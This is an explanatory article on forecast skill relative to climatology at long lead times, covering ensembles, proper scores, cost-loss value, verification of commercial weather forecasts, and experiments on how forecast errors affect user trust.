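# Forecasts worse than climatology at long lead times: what they do to user trust, and how to test for them

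## Climatology, lead time and skill

A climatological forecast uses only past observations for the place and time of year. For the high in Chicago on Christmas Day, it might be "about 33°F", whether issued on Christmas Eve or the summer before. Meteorologists call both this forecast and the record behind it climatology. The forecast costs almost nothing to issue once the record exists, so it is a natural baseline for systems that need satellites and supercomputers. Modern systems are much more accurate than climatology for the first few days ahead. Their advantage then shrinks, and some systems are on average worse than climatology at lead times of several weeks. Anyone who issues or buys long-range forecasts therefore needs to ask at what lead time a system becomes worse than climatology, how this affects users' trust, and whether forecasts beyond that point should be issued at all.

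### One date, three weeks away

On 4 December, the simplest climatological forecast of Chicago's maximum temperature on 25 December is 33°F. This is the average of the city's thirty Christmas Day highs from 1991 to 2020, rounded from 32.9°F. The National Weather Service's *Christmas climate* (2024) lists the highs for every Christmas Day from 1872 to 2023.

The climatological high of 33°F is a poor guide to any particular Christmas. The actual high came within 5°F of that value in only 10 of the 30 years, and it ranged as far as 9°F in 1996 and 57°F in 2019. Forecasting 33°F every year would have produced an average error of about 9°F.

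The fuller form of climatology treats each of the thirty years as equally likely to recur. This turns the readings into a probability distribution, which keeps the spread that the average omits. There is one chance in three of a high of 27°F or below, one in three of 29 to 37°F, and one in three of 39°F or above. There are 14 chances in 30 that the temperature never rises above freezing. A person deciding whether to order road salt can use that last figure, whereas the average, which is just above freezing, would suggest a thaw. The National Weather Service's *Christmas Day Weather History for Peoria* gives both forms for another Illinois city. The normal high there is 36°F, but the high was 32°F or lower in 47% of years.

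Thirty years of records provide only thirty readings for a given date, which is a small sample. Chicago's high on Christmas Day 2023 was 59°F, warmer than on any Christmas Day from 1991 to 2020, so a distribution made from those years alone would have given that temperature zero probability. The choice of years therefore matters when forecasts are tested against climatology.

### Lead time and ensembles

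The lead time of a forecast is the time between its issue and the moment or period it is about. For the Christmas forecast of 4 December, it is 21 days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that runs one of the main global forecasting systems. In its *Forecaster User Guide*, the medium range runs to day 15, the subseasonal range from day 16 to day 42, and the seasonal range for months beyond that. (Others use "subseasonal" for lead times from about two weeks to two months.) The Christmas forecast is subseasonal, and at that range ECMWF concentrates on the probability of departures from normal over seven-day periods. *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, a page from a Penn State meteorology course, warns students about apps and websites that instead give a specific high for each day several weeks or even months ahead.

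A forecasting model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how the weather will develop. The estimate is never exact, so forecasters run the model many times, from slightly different starting states or with slightly different versions of the model. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 20 of 50 members forecast a high at or below freezing for 25 December, the simplest interpretation is a 40% chance that the temperature won't rise above freezing that day.

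The spread of the ensemble members shows how uncertain the forecast is. The members might range from 10 to 55°F in a forecast made on 4 December, but only from 30 to 35°F in one made on 23 December. ECMWF explains to forecasters that the members gradually move apart as the forecast proceeds, while their average loses the less predictable detail.

### Accuracy and skill

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to what happened. Skill is accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast, such as climatology, that needs no insight into the coming weather. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research distinguishes the two because weather that is easier to forecast can by itself make forecasts more accurate. A run of correct forecasts of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is highly accurate, but climatology would have been right just as often.

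The usual references are climatology and persistence, the assumption that present conditions will continue. A skill score expresses the comparison as one number. In the general form that the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary* gives, it is

skill score = (forecast's score − reference's score) ÷ (perfect score − reference's score)

When the score is an average error, the perfect score is 0, so the expression reduces to one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's error.

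In the Chicago example, climatology, as a single number, errs by 9°F on average. A system that errs by 6°F has a skill score of 1 − 6/9, or about +0.33. A system that errs by 9°F scores 0, and its users would have done equally well with the old records. A system that errs by 12°F has negative skill, with a score of 1 − 12/9, or about −0.33. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, advises that when skill is negative, one might as well use the standard forecast, here climatology.

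*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* describes a positive skill score as the share of the possible improvement, from the reference to a perfect forecast, that the system achieves. The score cannot exceed 1, but it has no natural lower limit because a forecast can be many times worse than climatology.

Any such number describes an average over many forecasts, because luck decides single cases. Chicago's Christmas high in 1998 was exactly 33°F, the climatological average, so no forecast could have beaten climatology that day, whereas almost any mild guess would have beaten it in 2019. The number also depends on the reference forecast used for comparison. *Skill Score Explanation* (2003), from the Climate Prediction Center, the American office responsible for outlooks beyond the first week, describes a score in which zero means no better than a randomly selected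 forecast, so a system can score above zero and still do worse than climatology.

### Why skill fades

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states develop into quite different weather within a week or two. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) describes small errors in the starting state that multiply by about 2.7 every few days. If, for illustration, "a few" means three, an initial error of 0.5°F in Chicago would grow to about 10°F after nine days, which is roughly how much the temperature there ordinarily varies from one Christmas to another. Halving the initial error would delay that point by only about two days, which is why better observations lengthen useful forecasts slowly.

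Forecasts of small weather features lose skill sooner than forecasts of large ones, because smaller systems change faster. An older page of ECMWF's guide, *Forecast Error Growth*, put the limit of good forecasts at around two days for small weather systems and fronts, four for cyclones and eight for the long planetary waves that steer them. ECMWF expected these limits to lengthen as models improved.

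Influences that lie partly outside the atmosphere change even more slowly. Rauba and colleagues list patterns of sea surface temperature, soil moisture and snow, along with slow variations in the tropics. An unusually warm stretch of ocean on 4 December will probably still be warm on 25 December. It can raise the chance of a high of 39°F or above in Chicago from 33% to, say, 42%, but it cannot determine which day a cold front crosses the city. After about ten days, according to Rauba and colleagues, the members of an ensemble already cover nearly all the weather patterns that these slow influences allow, and any remaining skill comes from the influences themselves.

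This is why a vague forecast can stay skilful at longer lead times than a precise one. In an example from Penn State's course, a forecaster who cannot give the exact high temperature two weeks ahead may still be right that the pattern favours warmer conditions than normal.

### Why an ideal forecast ends at climatology

An ideal probabilistic forecast states the true probabilities given everything known when it is issued. If the forecast is an ensemble, the real outcome behaves statistically like one more member. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, describe how such an ensemble behaves as predictability is lost. Its behaviour depends on r, the correlation between members over many forecasts. This is close to 1 when the members agree on how each year will differ from normal, and 0 when they have nothing in common beyond the season. The variance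 of the members around their own average (their mean squared distance from it) is then the climatological variance multiplied by 1 − r.

Chicago's Christmas highs have a standard deviation of about 11°F. Combining this with Dirkson and Buehner's three example values of r gives the following results for a large ideal ensemble.

| Predictability | r | Spread of the members (standard deviation) | Typical distance of the ensemble average from 33°F | Skill score of the ensemble average (squared errors) |
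|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 2.5°F | 10.7°F | 0.95 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 7°F | 8.5°F | 0.6 |
| None | 0 | 11°F | 0°F | 0 |

At short lead times the ensemble members are close together, and their average is far from normal when the coming weather is too. As r falls, the members spread out and their average moves back towards 33°F. At r = 0 the ensemble has the same centre and spread as the record of past Christmases, so it matches climatology. Longer lead times don't change it further, because it has no information left to lose.

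The last column follows from the others. In a large ideal ensemble, the mean squared error of the ensemble average equals the variance of the members, which is 1 − r times climatology's mean squared error. The skill score is therefore 1 − (1 − r) = r, and in a large ensemble r cannot be negative. A small ensemble scores slightly lower because its average is a little noisy. With fifty ideal members, the final score would be −0.02.

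The result holds for whole distributions as well as for averages. Forecasters judge probabilities with proper scores, which have their best expected value when forecasters state the probabilities they believe. Under such a score, no forecast can be expected to do better than the true distribution given present knowledge. On average, the true distribution therefore matches or beats climatology, and the two tie only when they are the same. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) builds on the same idea, which it takes from DelSole and Tippett, and treats a variable as predictable for as long as the forecast distribution differs from the climatological one.

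### How a real forecast falls below zero

A single model run cannot show that uncertainty grows with lead time. Three weeks ahead, it still predicts one definite temperature for Christmas Day, such as 48°F or 12°F, even though it no longer has any connection to that day's weather. By then it is no more accurate than the temperature from a past Christmas picked at random. The error of a random pick combines two independent departures from normal, the real day's and the picked day's, so their variances add. In Chicago, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 11°F for the climatological average and about 15.5°F for the random pick, which gives a skill score of −0.41 on that measure.

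ECMWF (2015) derives the same excess of 41% for any model whose weather varies as much as real weather does. It concludes that a good model's errors must exceed climatology's at some lead time, but that the errors of forecasts meant for users should not. Negative skill in a raw single run therefore does not prove that the model is bad, though nobody should give users that run as a forecast for that date.

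Scoring worse than climatology is harder to justify for an ensemble than for a single forecast, because an ensemble's spread can show that the information has run out. Suppose that on 4 December most members lie between 40 and 46°F, and that in past years such agreement three weeks ahead did not help predict the outcome. The forecast distribution is then too narrow and in the wrong place, and over many years such forecasts will score worse than the thirty old readings. Rauba and colleagues, who are developing a competing machine-learning model, write that existing physics-based ensembles routinely do substantially worse than climatology at longer lead times. The ensembles' distributions still differ from climatology after the skill is gone, for reasons that include model drift and too little spread.

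As lead time increases, the skill of an ideal forecast relative to climatology falls to zero and stays there, while that of a faulty forecast keeps falling below zero. The point where it crosses zero is close to the horizon described in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, an ECMWF study, which is the lead time at which an ensemble stops being more skilful than a climatological distribution. That lead time varies widely with the variable, the region and the length of the averaging period. Two systems with the same horizon can still differ beyond it, with one giving users climatology and the other something worse.

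## Why a forecast should be at least as good as climatology at every lead time

People who use a forecast beyond the lead time at which its skill turns negative would do better, on average, using climatology. To prevent this, a probabilistic forecast should score at least as well as climatology at each lead time separately, on average over many cases and under a proper score.

The score must be proper because an improper one can rank a worthless forecast above climatology. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give the example of a linear score, the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For an event that occurs one time in five, climatology always states 20% and has an average error of 0.32. A forecaster who always states 0% has an average error of only 0.20. The Brier score, which is proper,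 averages the squared differences instead. It gives climatology 0.16 and the 0% forecast 0.20, so climatology ranks higher.

Testers also need to score each lead time separately. A system with skill scores of +0.5, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for weeks one to four of the forecast averages about +0.13, even though it is worse than climatology in weeks three and four.

### Two explicit statements

Zhao, Schepen and colleagues (2017), in *Should we use quantile mapping to post-process seasonal GCM precipitation forecasts?*, use "coherence" to mean being at least as skilful as climatology. (The word has an unrelated meaning in probability theory.) They study post-processing, the statistical correction of raw model output using past forecasts and observations. The fuller journal paper, *How Suitable is Quantile Mapping For Postprocessing GCM Precipitation Forecasts?*, makes coherence one of three aims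 of post-processing, alongside removing bias and giving the ensemble a reliable spread. Removing bias does not ensure coherence, because forecasts of Chicago's Christmas high could correctly average 33°F over many years and still be randomly too warm or too cold each year. Zhao and colleagues found that quantile mapping, a popular correction method, removes bias well but cannot guarantee coherence.

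Rauba and colleagues argue that if a system is worse than a trivial reference for part of its range, it is unclear when and how users should trust it. If it is at least as good as climatology at every lead time up to some limit, users can rely on it alone throughout that range, without adding a separate baseline. They infer this from skill scores, not from how users behave. Most of them work for Salient, a company that sells forecasts, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

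### A free forecast to fall back on

Climatology takes almost no effort to produce, so no forecaster has to issue anything worse. If a system is skilful up to day 15, the forecaster can issue its output to day 15 and climatology from day 16. Knowing where the skill ends requires a record of past forecasts, which a new system may not have. The argument therefore applies most strongly to an organisation that has scored its own forecasts, found that they are worse than climatology at some lead times, and still issues them at those lead times.

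Other forecasts also require no skill, and some, such as random probabilities, are easier to beat than climatology. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilful forecast, which is climatology under the Brier score. For an event with frequency o, a constant probability p has an expected score of o(1 − o) + (p − o)², which is lowest when p equals o. Random probabilities that average o do worse than climatology by exactly their variance.

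Some researchers have used random draws from climatology as the reference, because a small ensemble is noisy and scores poorly against the full climatological distribution even when the underlying model is sound. Developers can use that comparison to check whether the model contains any information. But the forecasts that users receive should be compared with the full distribution, because users can get it for free.

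The requirement sets a minimum and cannot rank systems. A forecaster who always issues climatology meets it at every lead time, with a skill score of 0, but adds no information to the historical records. A system that scores +0.3 in week two and −0.05 in week four fails, although most people would prefer it to climatology. The sensible response is to repair or replace the week-four forecast, so that the system passes and keeps its advantage in week two.

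### Extra information should not make a forecast worse

An ideal forecast matches or beats climatology on average because it makes full use of both today's observations and the historical record. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved more generally, in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, that extra information cannot worsen an ideal forecast's expected proper score. An imperfect climatology, such as one built from too few years, cannot beat the ideal forecast on average either.

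The theorem covers only correctly specified forecasts, and real ones have errors. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, gives an exact account of what the errors cost under the logarithmic score. This score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened, and its unit is the nat. The expected result is

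improvement over climatology = information available − cost of the forecast's errors

The information available is the mutual information between present knowledge and the future outcome, an identity that Catt takes from DelSole's work on climate. The penalty for errors is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the issued distribution is from the true one. Neither term can be negative, so a forecast is worse than climatology only when the penalty for its errors exceeds the available information.

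One of Catt's examples shows how this can happen as lead time grows. Each day's departure from normal is 0.95 times the previous day's, plus random noise. This might describe a lake's temperature better than the air's. Suppose the forecaster always gets the centre of the distribution right but makes the spread a quarter too narrow.

| Lead time | Information available (nats) | Cost of the narrow spread (nats) | Improvement over climatology (nats) |
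|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.16 | 0.10 | +1.06 |
| 10 days | 0.22 | 0.10 | +0.12 |
| 21 days | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The fault is the same at every lead time. It hardly matters on the first day, but from day 17 onwards it worsens the forecast more than the forecaster's information improves it. Catt notes that poor performance against the baseline may reflect a lack of information rather than a poor model. A lack of information can explain a score of zero, but not a true average below zero.

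Another reason to test every lead time is that information doesn't always decline steadily as lead time increases. In Catt's example of a monthly series with a strong yearly dependence, the current value alone gives almost no information about the value six months ahead (0.0004 nats) but much more about the value twelve months ahead (0.49 nats).

Bayes' theorem gives the proper way to revise a climatological probability using model output. In *Bayesian Processor of Output*, Krzysztofowicz proposes revising the probability of an event according to how often similar output has come before the event and before its absence. Suppose a freeze has a climatological probability of 20%. If today's model output has been three times as likely before a freeze as before no freeze, the probability rises to 43%. At a lead time where the output is equally likely before a freeze and before no freeze, the probability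 stays at 20%, so the forecast automatically returns to climatology.

In practice, forecasters must estimate these likelihoods from a limited number of past forecasts. Krzysztofowicz's example has 310 days of observations for the climatological probability but only 124 days with matching model output. With so few cases, even a careful correction can leave a forecast slightly below climatology. The requirement can be met in principle, but a small negative score does not necessarily mean the system is broken.

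An average skill score below zero can also hide useful forecasts. Long-range forecasts are often better in particular situations, such as during a strong El Niño, when unusually warm water in the tropical Pacific alters weather patterns far away. Suppose that a system's skill score is +0.2 in one case out of ten and −0.05 in the others, and that climatology is equally accurate in both groups. The overall score is −0.025, but withdrawing the system would remove the good forecasts along with the bad. If the forecaster can recognise the favourable cases when issuing the forecast, it is better to use the model for those and climatology for the rest, which raises the overall score to +0.02. This is a good argument against withdrawing whole systems, but the forecasts issued should still be at least as good as climatology. A system can also meet that requirement over the whole year but do worse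 than climatology every summer, so forecasters with enough cases should check the seasons separately.

### What bad probabilities cost

Suppose a contractor must decide three weeks ahead whether to protect a building site against a hard freeze. The freeze comes one time in five and does $10,000 of damage to an unprotected site. Protection costs $2,500 and prevents all the damage. This is an example of the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. The contractor's cost-loss ratio is 2,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.25.

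If the probability of a freeze is q, the expected damage to an unprotected site is q × $10,000. Protection is cheaper whenever q is above 0.25. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives the same rule, that users should act when the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio.

With climatology alone, the probability of a freeze is always 20%, so the contractor never protects the site and loses $2,000 per decision on average. With perfect forecasts, the contractor would pay for protection only before a freeze, at an average cost of $500 per decision.

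Suppose the contractor follows an uninformative forecast. It gives a 40% chance of a freeze half the time and 0% the other half, but the true chance is 20% in both cases. The contractor protects the site when the forecast is 40%, at an average cost of $1,250 per decision. When the forecast is 0%, the site is unprotected and a freeze still comes one time in five, which adds an average of $1,000 per decision. The total is $2,250, or 0.225 of the potential loss, compared with 0.20 using climatology.

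Relative economic value puts this on a scale where climatology is 0 and perfect forecasts are 1:

relative value = (expense with climatology − expense with the forecast) ÷ (expense with climatology − expense with perfect forecasts)

For the contractor, the measure is (2,000 − 2,250) ÷ (2,000 − 500), or about −0.17. ECMWF describes it as lying between 0 and 1, which is true for a user who goes back to climatology whenever that is cheaper. It can fall below 0 for a user who trusts a bad forecast.

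The Brier score adds up such losses over many users. Richardson cites the result that the Brier skill score equals the overall value of a forecast to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The contractor's forecast has a Brier score of 0.20 against climatology's 0.16, so its skill score is −0.25. If all those users acted on its probabilities instead of climatology, their combined extra losses would equal a quarter of what perfect forecasts would have saved them.

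Some users can still gain from a forecast whose Brier score is worse than climatology's. A second hypothetical forecast gives a 60% chance of a freeze when the true chance is 30%, and 0% when the true chance is 10%. Each case occurs half the time. This forecast separates higher-risk from lower-risk cases but greatly exaggerates the difference, and its Brier score is also 0.20. The table compares the relative value of both forecasts for four users, and includes the second forecast with its probabilities corrected to 30% and 10%.

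| Cost-loss ratio | Best policy with climatology | No information | Exaggerated | Exaggerated, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always protect | −1.88 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 0.125 | Always protect | −0.38 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 0.25 | Never protect | −0.17 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 0.50 | Never protect | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |

The contractor, with a ratio of 0.25, does well with the exaggerated forecast because 60% and 30% are both above the threshold and so lead to the same decision. Someone with a ratio of 0.50 protects when it isn't worth the cost and loses heavily. The lower ratios in the table are realistic. Richardson quotes estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter.

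Zhao and colleagues call coherence "a necessary precursor for forecasts to have economic value". This is true under the Brier score for a group of users who have evenly spread ratios and take the probabilities at face value. But it is too strong as a claim about every user, as the contractor's gain of 0.17 shows.

In Richardson's example from spring 2002, ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of unusually high pressure-surface heights over the northern extratropics had no Brier skill after day 8. Yet their ROC skill score, which measures how well the forecasts separate events from non-events regardless of whether the stated probabilities are right, stayed above 40% to day 10. The forecasts could still have helped users who had worked out their own thresholds from past results.

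The best answer to this objection is to recalibrate the forecast. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert compares the scores of the issued forecast, the recalibrated forecast and climatology. In the exaggerated forecast, the information improves the Brier score by 0.01 and the bad calibration worsens it by 0.05. Recalibration removes the 0.05 penalty and raises the skill score from −0.25 to +0.06. No user in the table then does worse than with climatology. This holds for any calibrated forecast in the cost-loss model, because each user takes the cheaper option at every stated probability, and over many decisions that cannot cost more than always protecting or never protecting.

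Richardson shows that several of this simple model's assumptions can be relaxed. Protection may prevent only part of the damage, and the ratio then compares the cost of protection with the damage it can prevent. A contractor who could not survive a $10,000 loss might act at a probability of 15%, and the same formulas work with that lower threshold. The formulas still assume that the consequences stay the same from one decision to the next. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* relaxes this assumption by adding losses that build on one another and trust that declines after repeated false alarms, so a bad forecast can also reduce the value of later ones.

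### Who can find the crossing point

The contractor would lose nothing by ignoring a worthless forecast, but would first have to know it was worthless. A 40% chance of a freeze looks the same on a screen whether the forecast is for three days or three weeks ahead. To find the lead time at which a system becomes worse than climatology, a user needs years of its past forecasts, the matching observations and a suitable climatology. Temperature, rain and wind each need a separate test. The result also depends on how the tester builds the climatology, so Rauba and colleagues call their crossing points indicative rather than sharp limits. A forecaster can do this work once for all users, so that they don't each have to do it themselves.

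If nobody does this, users have to judge the system by their general impression of it. *Getting the Most out of Ensemble Forecasts* presents a theoretical model in which the value people see in forecasts is highly sensitive to how accurate they believe the forecasts are. In most cases, they see no value unless they believe the accuracy is high. If poor forecasts for week four lowered that belief for the whole system, users might also stop using good forecasts for week one. Evidence about users is needed to tell whether they really react this way.

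Some users don't need this protection. An energy trading firm may have its own meteorologists, who score every system they buy and correct it or switch to climatology where it fails. They may prefer raw output, because someone else's correction can interfere with their own. A forecaster can supply the raw output separately, labelled as uncorrected, and still meet the requirement in the forecasts for everyone else. Without the corrected version, each firm has to make the same corrections itself, and redo them whenever the forecaster changes the model.

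Splicing can also be harder than swapping one probability for another. Suppose a reservoir operator needs the probability of heavy total rainfall over days 11 to 20, but the system's forecasts are worse than climatology after day 15. The operator has to join five days of model rain to five days of climatological rain. The chance of a very wet ten days depends on how often a wet spell continues across the join, and separate probabilities for the two periods don't include that information.

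For such work, the operator may want the raw ensemble members themselves. Each is a continuous, physically plausible sequence of weather that the operator can feed into a river model, which isn't possible with a table of probabilities. Climatology can also supply sequences. Rauba and colleagues build theirs from unbroken runs of days in past years, so that temperature, wind and rain remain consistent with one another and from day to day. The operator can run the river model from today's water levels with the weather of each past year in turn. But only the raw members begin with today's weather, which is a reason to keep them as scenarios even at lead times where their probabilities fail the test. If 10 of 50 members produce a flood in week four, the operator can use those 10 to plan for a flood, but shouldn't take the chance of one to be 20%.

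## What is known about the effect on users' trust

The argument that poor long-range forecasts damage trust depends on three claims: that the public has received forecasts worse than climatology, that users notice, and that their trust then falls. Tests of American consumer forecasts support the first claim, at least for 2004 to 2013. There is much less evidence that users notice. Experiments show that people trust forecasts less after seeing them fail, but the experimenters varied the size of the errors or the number of false alarms, not skill relative to climatology.

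### Rain forecasts from two companies

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 rain probabilities from The Weather Channel's website with observations at 42 US locations. The forecasts date from November 2004 to January 2006 and run from the same day to nine days ahead. Each gives the chance of rain during twelve daytime hours, and it rained in about 21% of those periods. Someone who always forecast that frequency would have done worse than The Weather Channel up to day 6, about as well on day 7, and better on days 8 and 9.

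In a much larger follow-up, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim scored 12.8 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel again fell below climatology on day 8. CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses, fell below it on day 7 and then got worse. The National Weather Service, which they tested only to day 3, had positive skill throughout. The table gives Brier skill scores relative to the frequency of rain in each sample.

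| Lead time | Weather Channel, 2004–06 | Weather Channel, 2008–10, October–March | Weather Channel, 2008–10, April–September | CustomWeather, 2008–10, October–March | CustomWeather, 2008–10, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | +0.32 | +0.42 | +0.33 | +0.44 | +0.31 |
| 3 days | +0.16 | +0.27 | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| 6 days | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| 7 days | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
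| 8 days | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| 9 days | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| 14 days | none issued | none issued | none issued | −0.27 | −0.20 |

Both studies calculated climatology from the frequency of rain in the test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. This gave climatology an advantage, but one too small to explain the negative scores. Using a long-term frequency of 24%, for example, instead of the observed 21% would have worsened its Brier score by only about half a percent. The 2008 study also made climatology too easy to beat by using one frequency for all 42 places and all seasons. A separate climatology for each place and month would have scored better, so The Weather Channel, which tied with climatology on day 7, would probably have done worse than it. The later study also gives results for nine regions, each scored against its own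 rain frequency. On day 8, The Weather Channel did worse than climatology in eight of the nine regions in each half of the year.

The cause was mainly overconfidence. On day 8 of the first study, The Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain in 4,082 of 16,815 forecasts and a 50% chance in only 95. According to Bickel and colleagues, it avoided 50% on purpose because it believed users would take the figure as an admission of ignorance. But 50% is more than twice the usual frequency of rain, so it is a strong forecast. The company's meteorologists rarely edited anything beyond day 6, so users saw the computer's numbers for days 7 to 9 almost unchanged. On day 9, rain followed between 12% and 32% of the time, depending on the probability given, so forecasts of 0% or 60% were far too extreme.

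Bickel and Kim's figures also show that the forecasts contained almost as much information on day 8 as on day 7, when measured by the correlation between forecast and outcome (0.176 and 0.177). But the variance of the forecasts more than doubled from day 7 to day 8, and the skill score fell from 0.00 to −0.12. The best straight-line correction gives a skill score equal to the squared correlation, about +0.03 on both days.

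CustomWeather's fall from +0.15 to −0.10 in a single day also reflects a change of method. Its founder, Geoff Flint, told the researchers that the company's data after that point were coarse and contained no usable rain probabilities. The company had to derive probabilities from rainfall totals, and Flint agreed that this method needed work.

### Forecasts of a definite temperature

Single-number forecasts have had the same problem. In August 2013 AccuWeather began publishing daily forecasts for the next 45 days. Jon Nese, a Penn State meteorologist, had students record its forecasts of the daily high in 15 cities for 93 days that autumn and compare the errors with those of climatology (the 1981–2010 averages). Nese described the results in a guest post, and ZestSync has a copy titled *Students put AccuWeather long-range forecasts to the test*. AccuWeather's forecasts became less accurate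 than climatology at a lead time of 9 to 11 days, depending on the city. Three days ahead, 85% of its forecasts were within 5°F. Fifteen days ahead, 32% were wrong by 11°F or more, compared with 22% for climatology.

The students tested one season and one variable, but they scored every lead time in 15 places. The Philadelphia Inquirer checked 40 days of a single AccuWeather outlook for its city. The normal temperature was closer on 20 days and AccuWeather's forecast on 19, with one tie. The outlook had only one forecast at each lead time, so the result is weak evidence of where skill ends.

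AccuWeather later extended its daily forecasts to 90 days. Its founder, Joel Myers, said in a radio interview (Connecticut Public, *AccuWeather Launches '90-Day Forecast' To Help You Plan Ahead*, 2016) that a worthwhile forecast has to be more accurate than past normals, and that AccuWeather's forecasts are. The students applied the same requirement. Myers recommended the forecast for planning five days in Paris nearly three months ahead, but not for deciding whether to attend a particular baseball game. The students tested an earlier product, so their results do not directly refute him. However, he gave no figures, and said that AccuWeather attached no confidence number to the forecasts.

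Local television forecasts had a similar limit. In *7-Day, 10-Day, 14-Day Forecasts*, Schwartz (2007) described several years of checks in Philadelphia in which some outlets' forecasts were worse than climatology from day 8 and only NBC10's had even minimal skill out to day 10. Schwartz worked for NBC10, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

Forecasts have since improved. *Analysis of High Temperature Forecast Accuracy of Consumer Weather Forecasts from 2005-2016* (Rose and Floehr, 2017) uses nearly 200 million forecasts from ten providers, collected by Floehr's company, ForecastWatch. The typical error five days ahead fell from about 7°F to 5°F over the twelve years. The paper reports that forecasts for nine days ahead had "only recently" become slightly better than climatology. Despite the large dataset, the evidence for this is a chart of just two unnamed providers, whose errors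 were nearly as large as climatology's in the early years and clearly smaller later. The climatology was also the average for 1971 to 2000, which was out of date by 2016 and easier to beat than a more recent average because the climate is warming.

These results are too old to show how today's apps perform. Testers have also begun to examine longer-range forecasts. ForecastWatch's *Fall 2025 Seasonal Outlook Accuracy Analysis* (2025) covers maps of expected temperature and precipitation from four major providers for September to November. Such maps describe a whole season, so they can't be used to test whether an app's forecast for one day three weeks ahead is better than climatology.

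### Whether users notice

A user would find it hard to discover these failures from experience. Suppose someone in one of the students' cities looked at a 15-day temperature forecast once a week for a year. At the rates that Nese reported, about 17 of the 52 forecasts would be wrong by 11°F or more. If the forecasts had been climatology, about 11 of them would have been. The user can't make this comparison because the app doesn't display the climatological forecast. Even with both sets of records, the user would need roughly 300 forecasts of each kind to tell rates of 32% and 22% apart reliably.

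Probability forecasts are even harder to judge. One dry Saturday doesn't show that a 60% chance of rain was wrong, so the user would have to count how often it rained after many 60% forecasts.

Most users will have seen newer forecasts by the time the forecast day arrives. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn gave students two successive forecasts of the same snowfall and asked how much snow they expected. In three experiments, the later forecast influenced the answer between 6 and 13 times as much as the earlier one. People who treat each new forecast as a replacement may never compare a three-week forecast with the outcome.

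An overconfident long-range forecast can jump from 60% to 0% and back as new model runs arrive, while a climatological forecast for a given date stays the same. Users might notice these jumps, a symptom of the overconfidence, without keeping records or waiting for the outcome.

Audiences and broadcasters have shown no sign of reacting strongly to poor long-range forecasts. The Weather Channel's website averaged over 20 million users a month at the time of the first study and over 41 million by the second, although its forecasts for days 8 and 9 were worse than climatology in both. But internet use was growing anyway, and people may have come for the next day's weather and ignored the rest. Schwartz recalls that in Philadelphia, a competitor introduced a 10-day forecast within days of NBC10 extending its own from five days to seven. The competitor evidently expected longer forecasts to attract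 viewers, and it may have been right even if the forecasts for the last few days were worthless.

ForecastWatch's *That's not what my weather app says*, by contrast, warns that apps can make the public think forecasts are less accurate by giving too much detail far into the future and too little indication of confidence. This is a plausible opinion from a company that measures forecast accuracy, but it is not a test of what users perceive.

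### What errors and changes do to trust

Experiments show participants the outcome immediately, so they don't depend on users noticing it themselves. Burgeno and Joslyn asked psychology students to advise schools on closing for snow. In each of 24 rounds, the students saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall, then had to recommend closure if they expected six inches or more. They could earn money for good decisions. After learning how much snow fell, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely".

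The researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast was correct or two inches off, and whether it repeated Monday's forecast or changed it. Both errors and changes reduced trust. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Effect of an error | Effect of a change | Average trust, changed but right | Average trust, unchanged but wrong |
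|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

The third experiment compared changes and errors most fairly. In the first two, every error crossed the six-inch line that determined the right decision, but only half of the changes did. In the third, every change crossed it. Changes then mattered almost as much as errors, and the students' preference for a forecast that was changed but right was no longer statistically significant. But in half of the third experiment's rounds with a wrong final forecast, Monday's forecast had been right, which may have made the error seem less serious.

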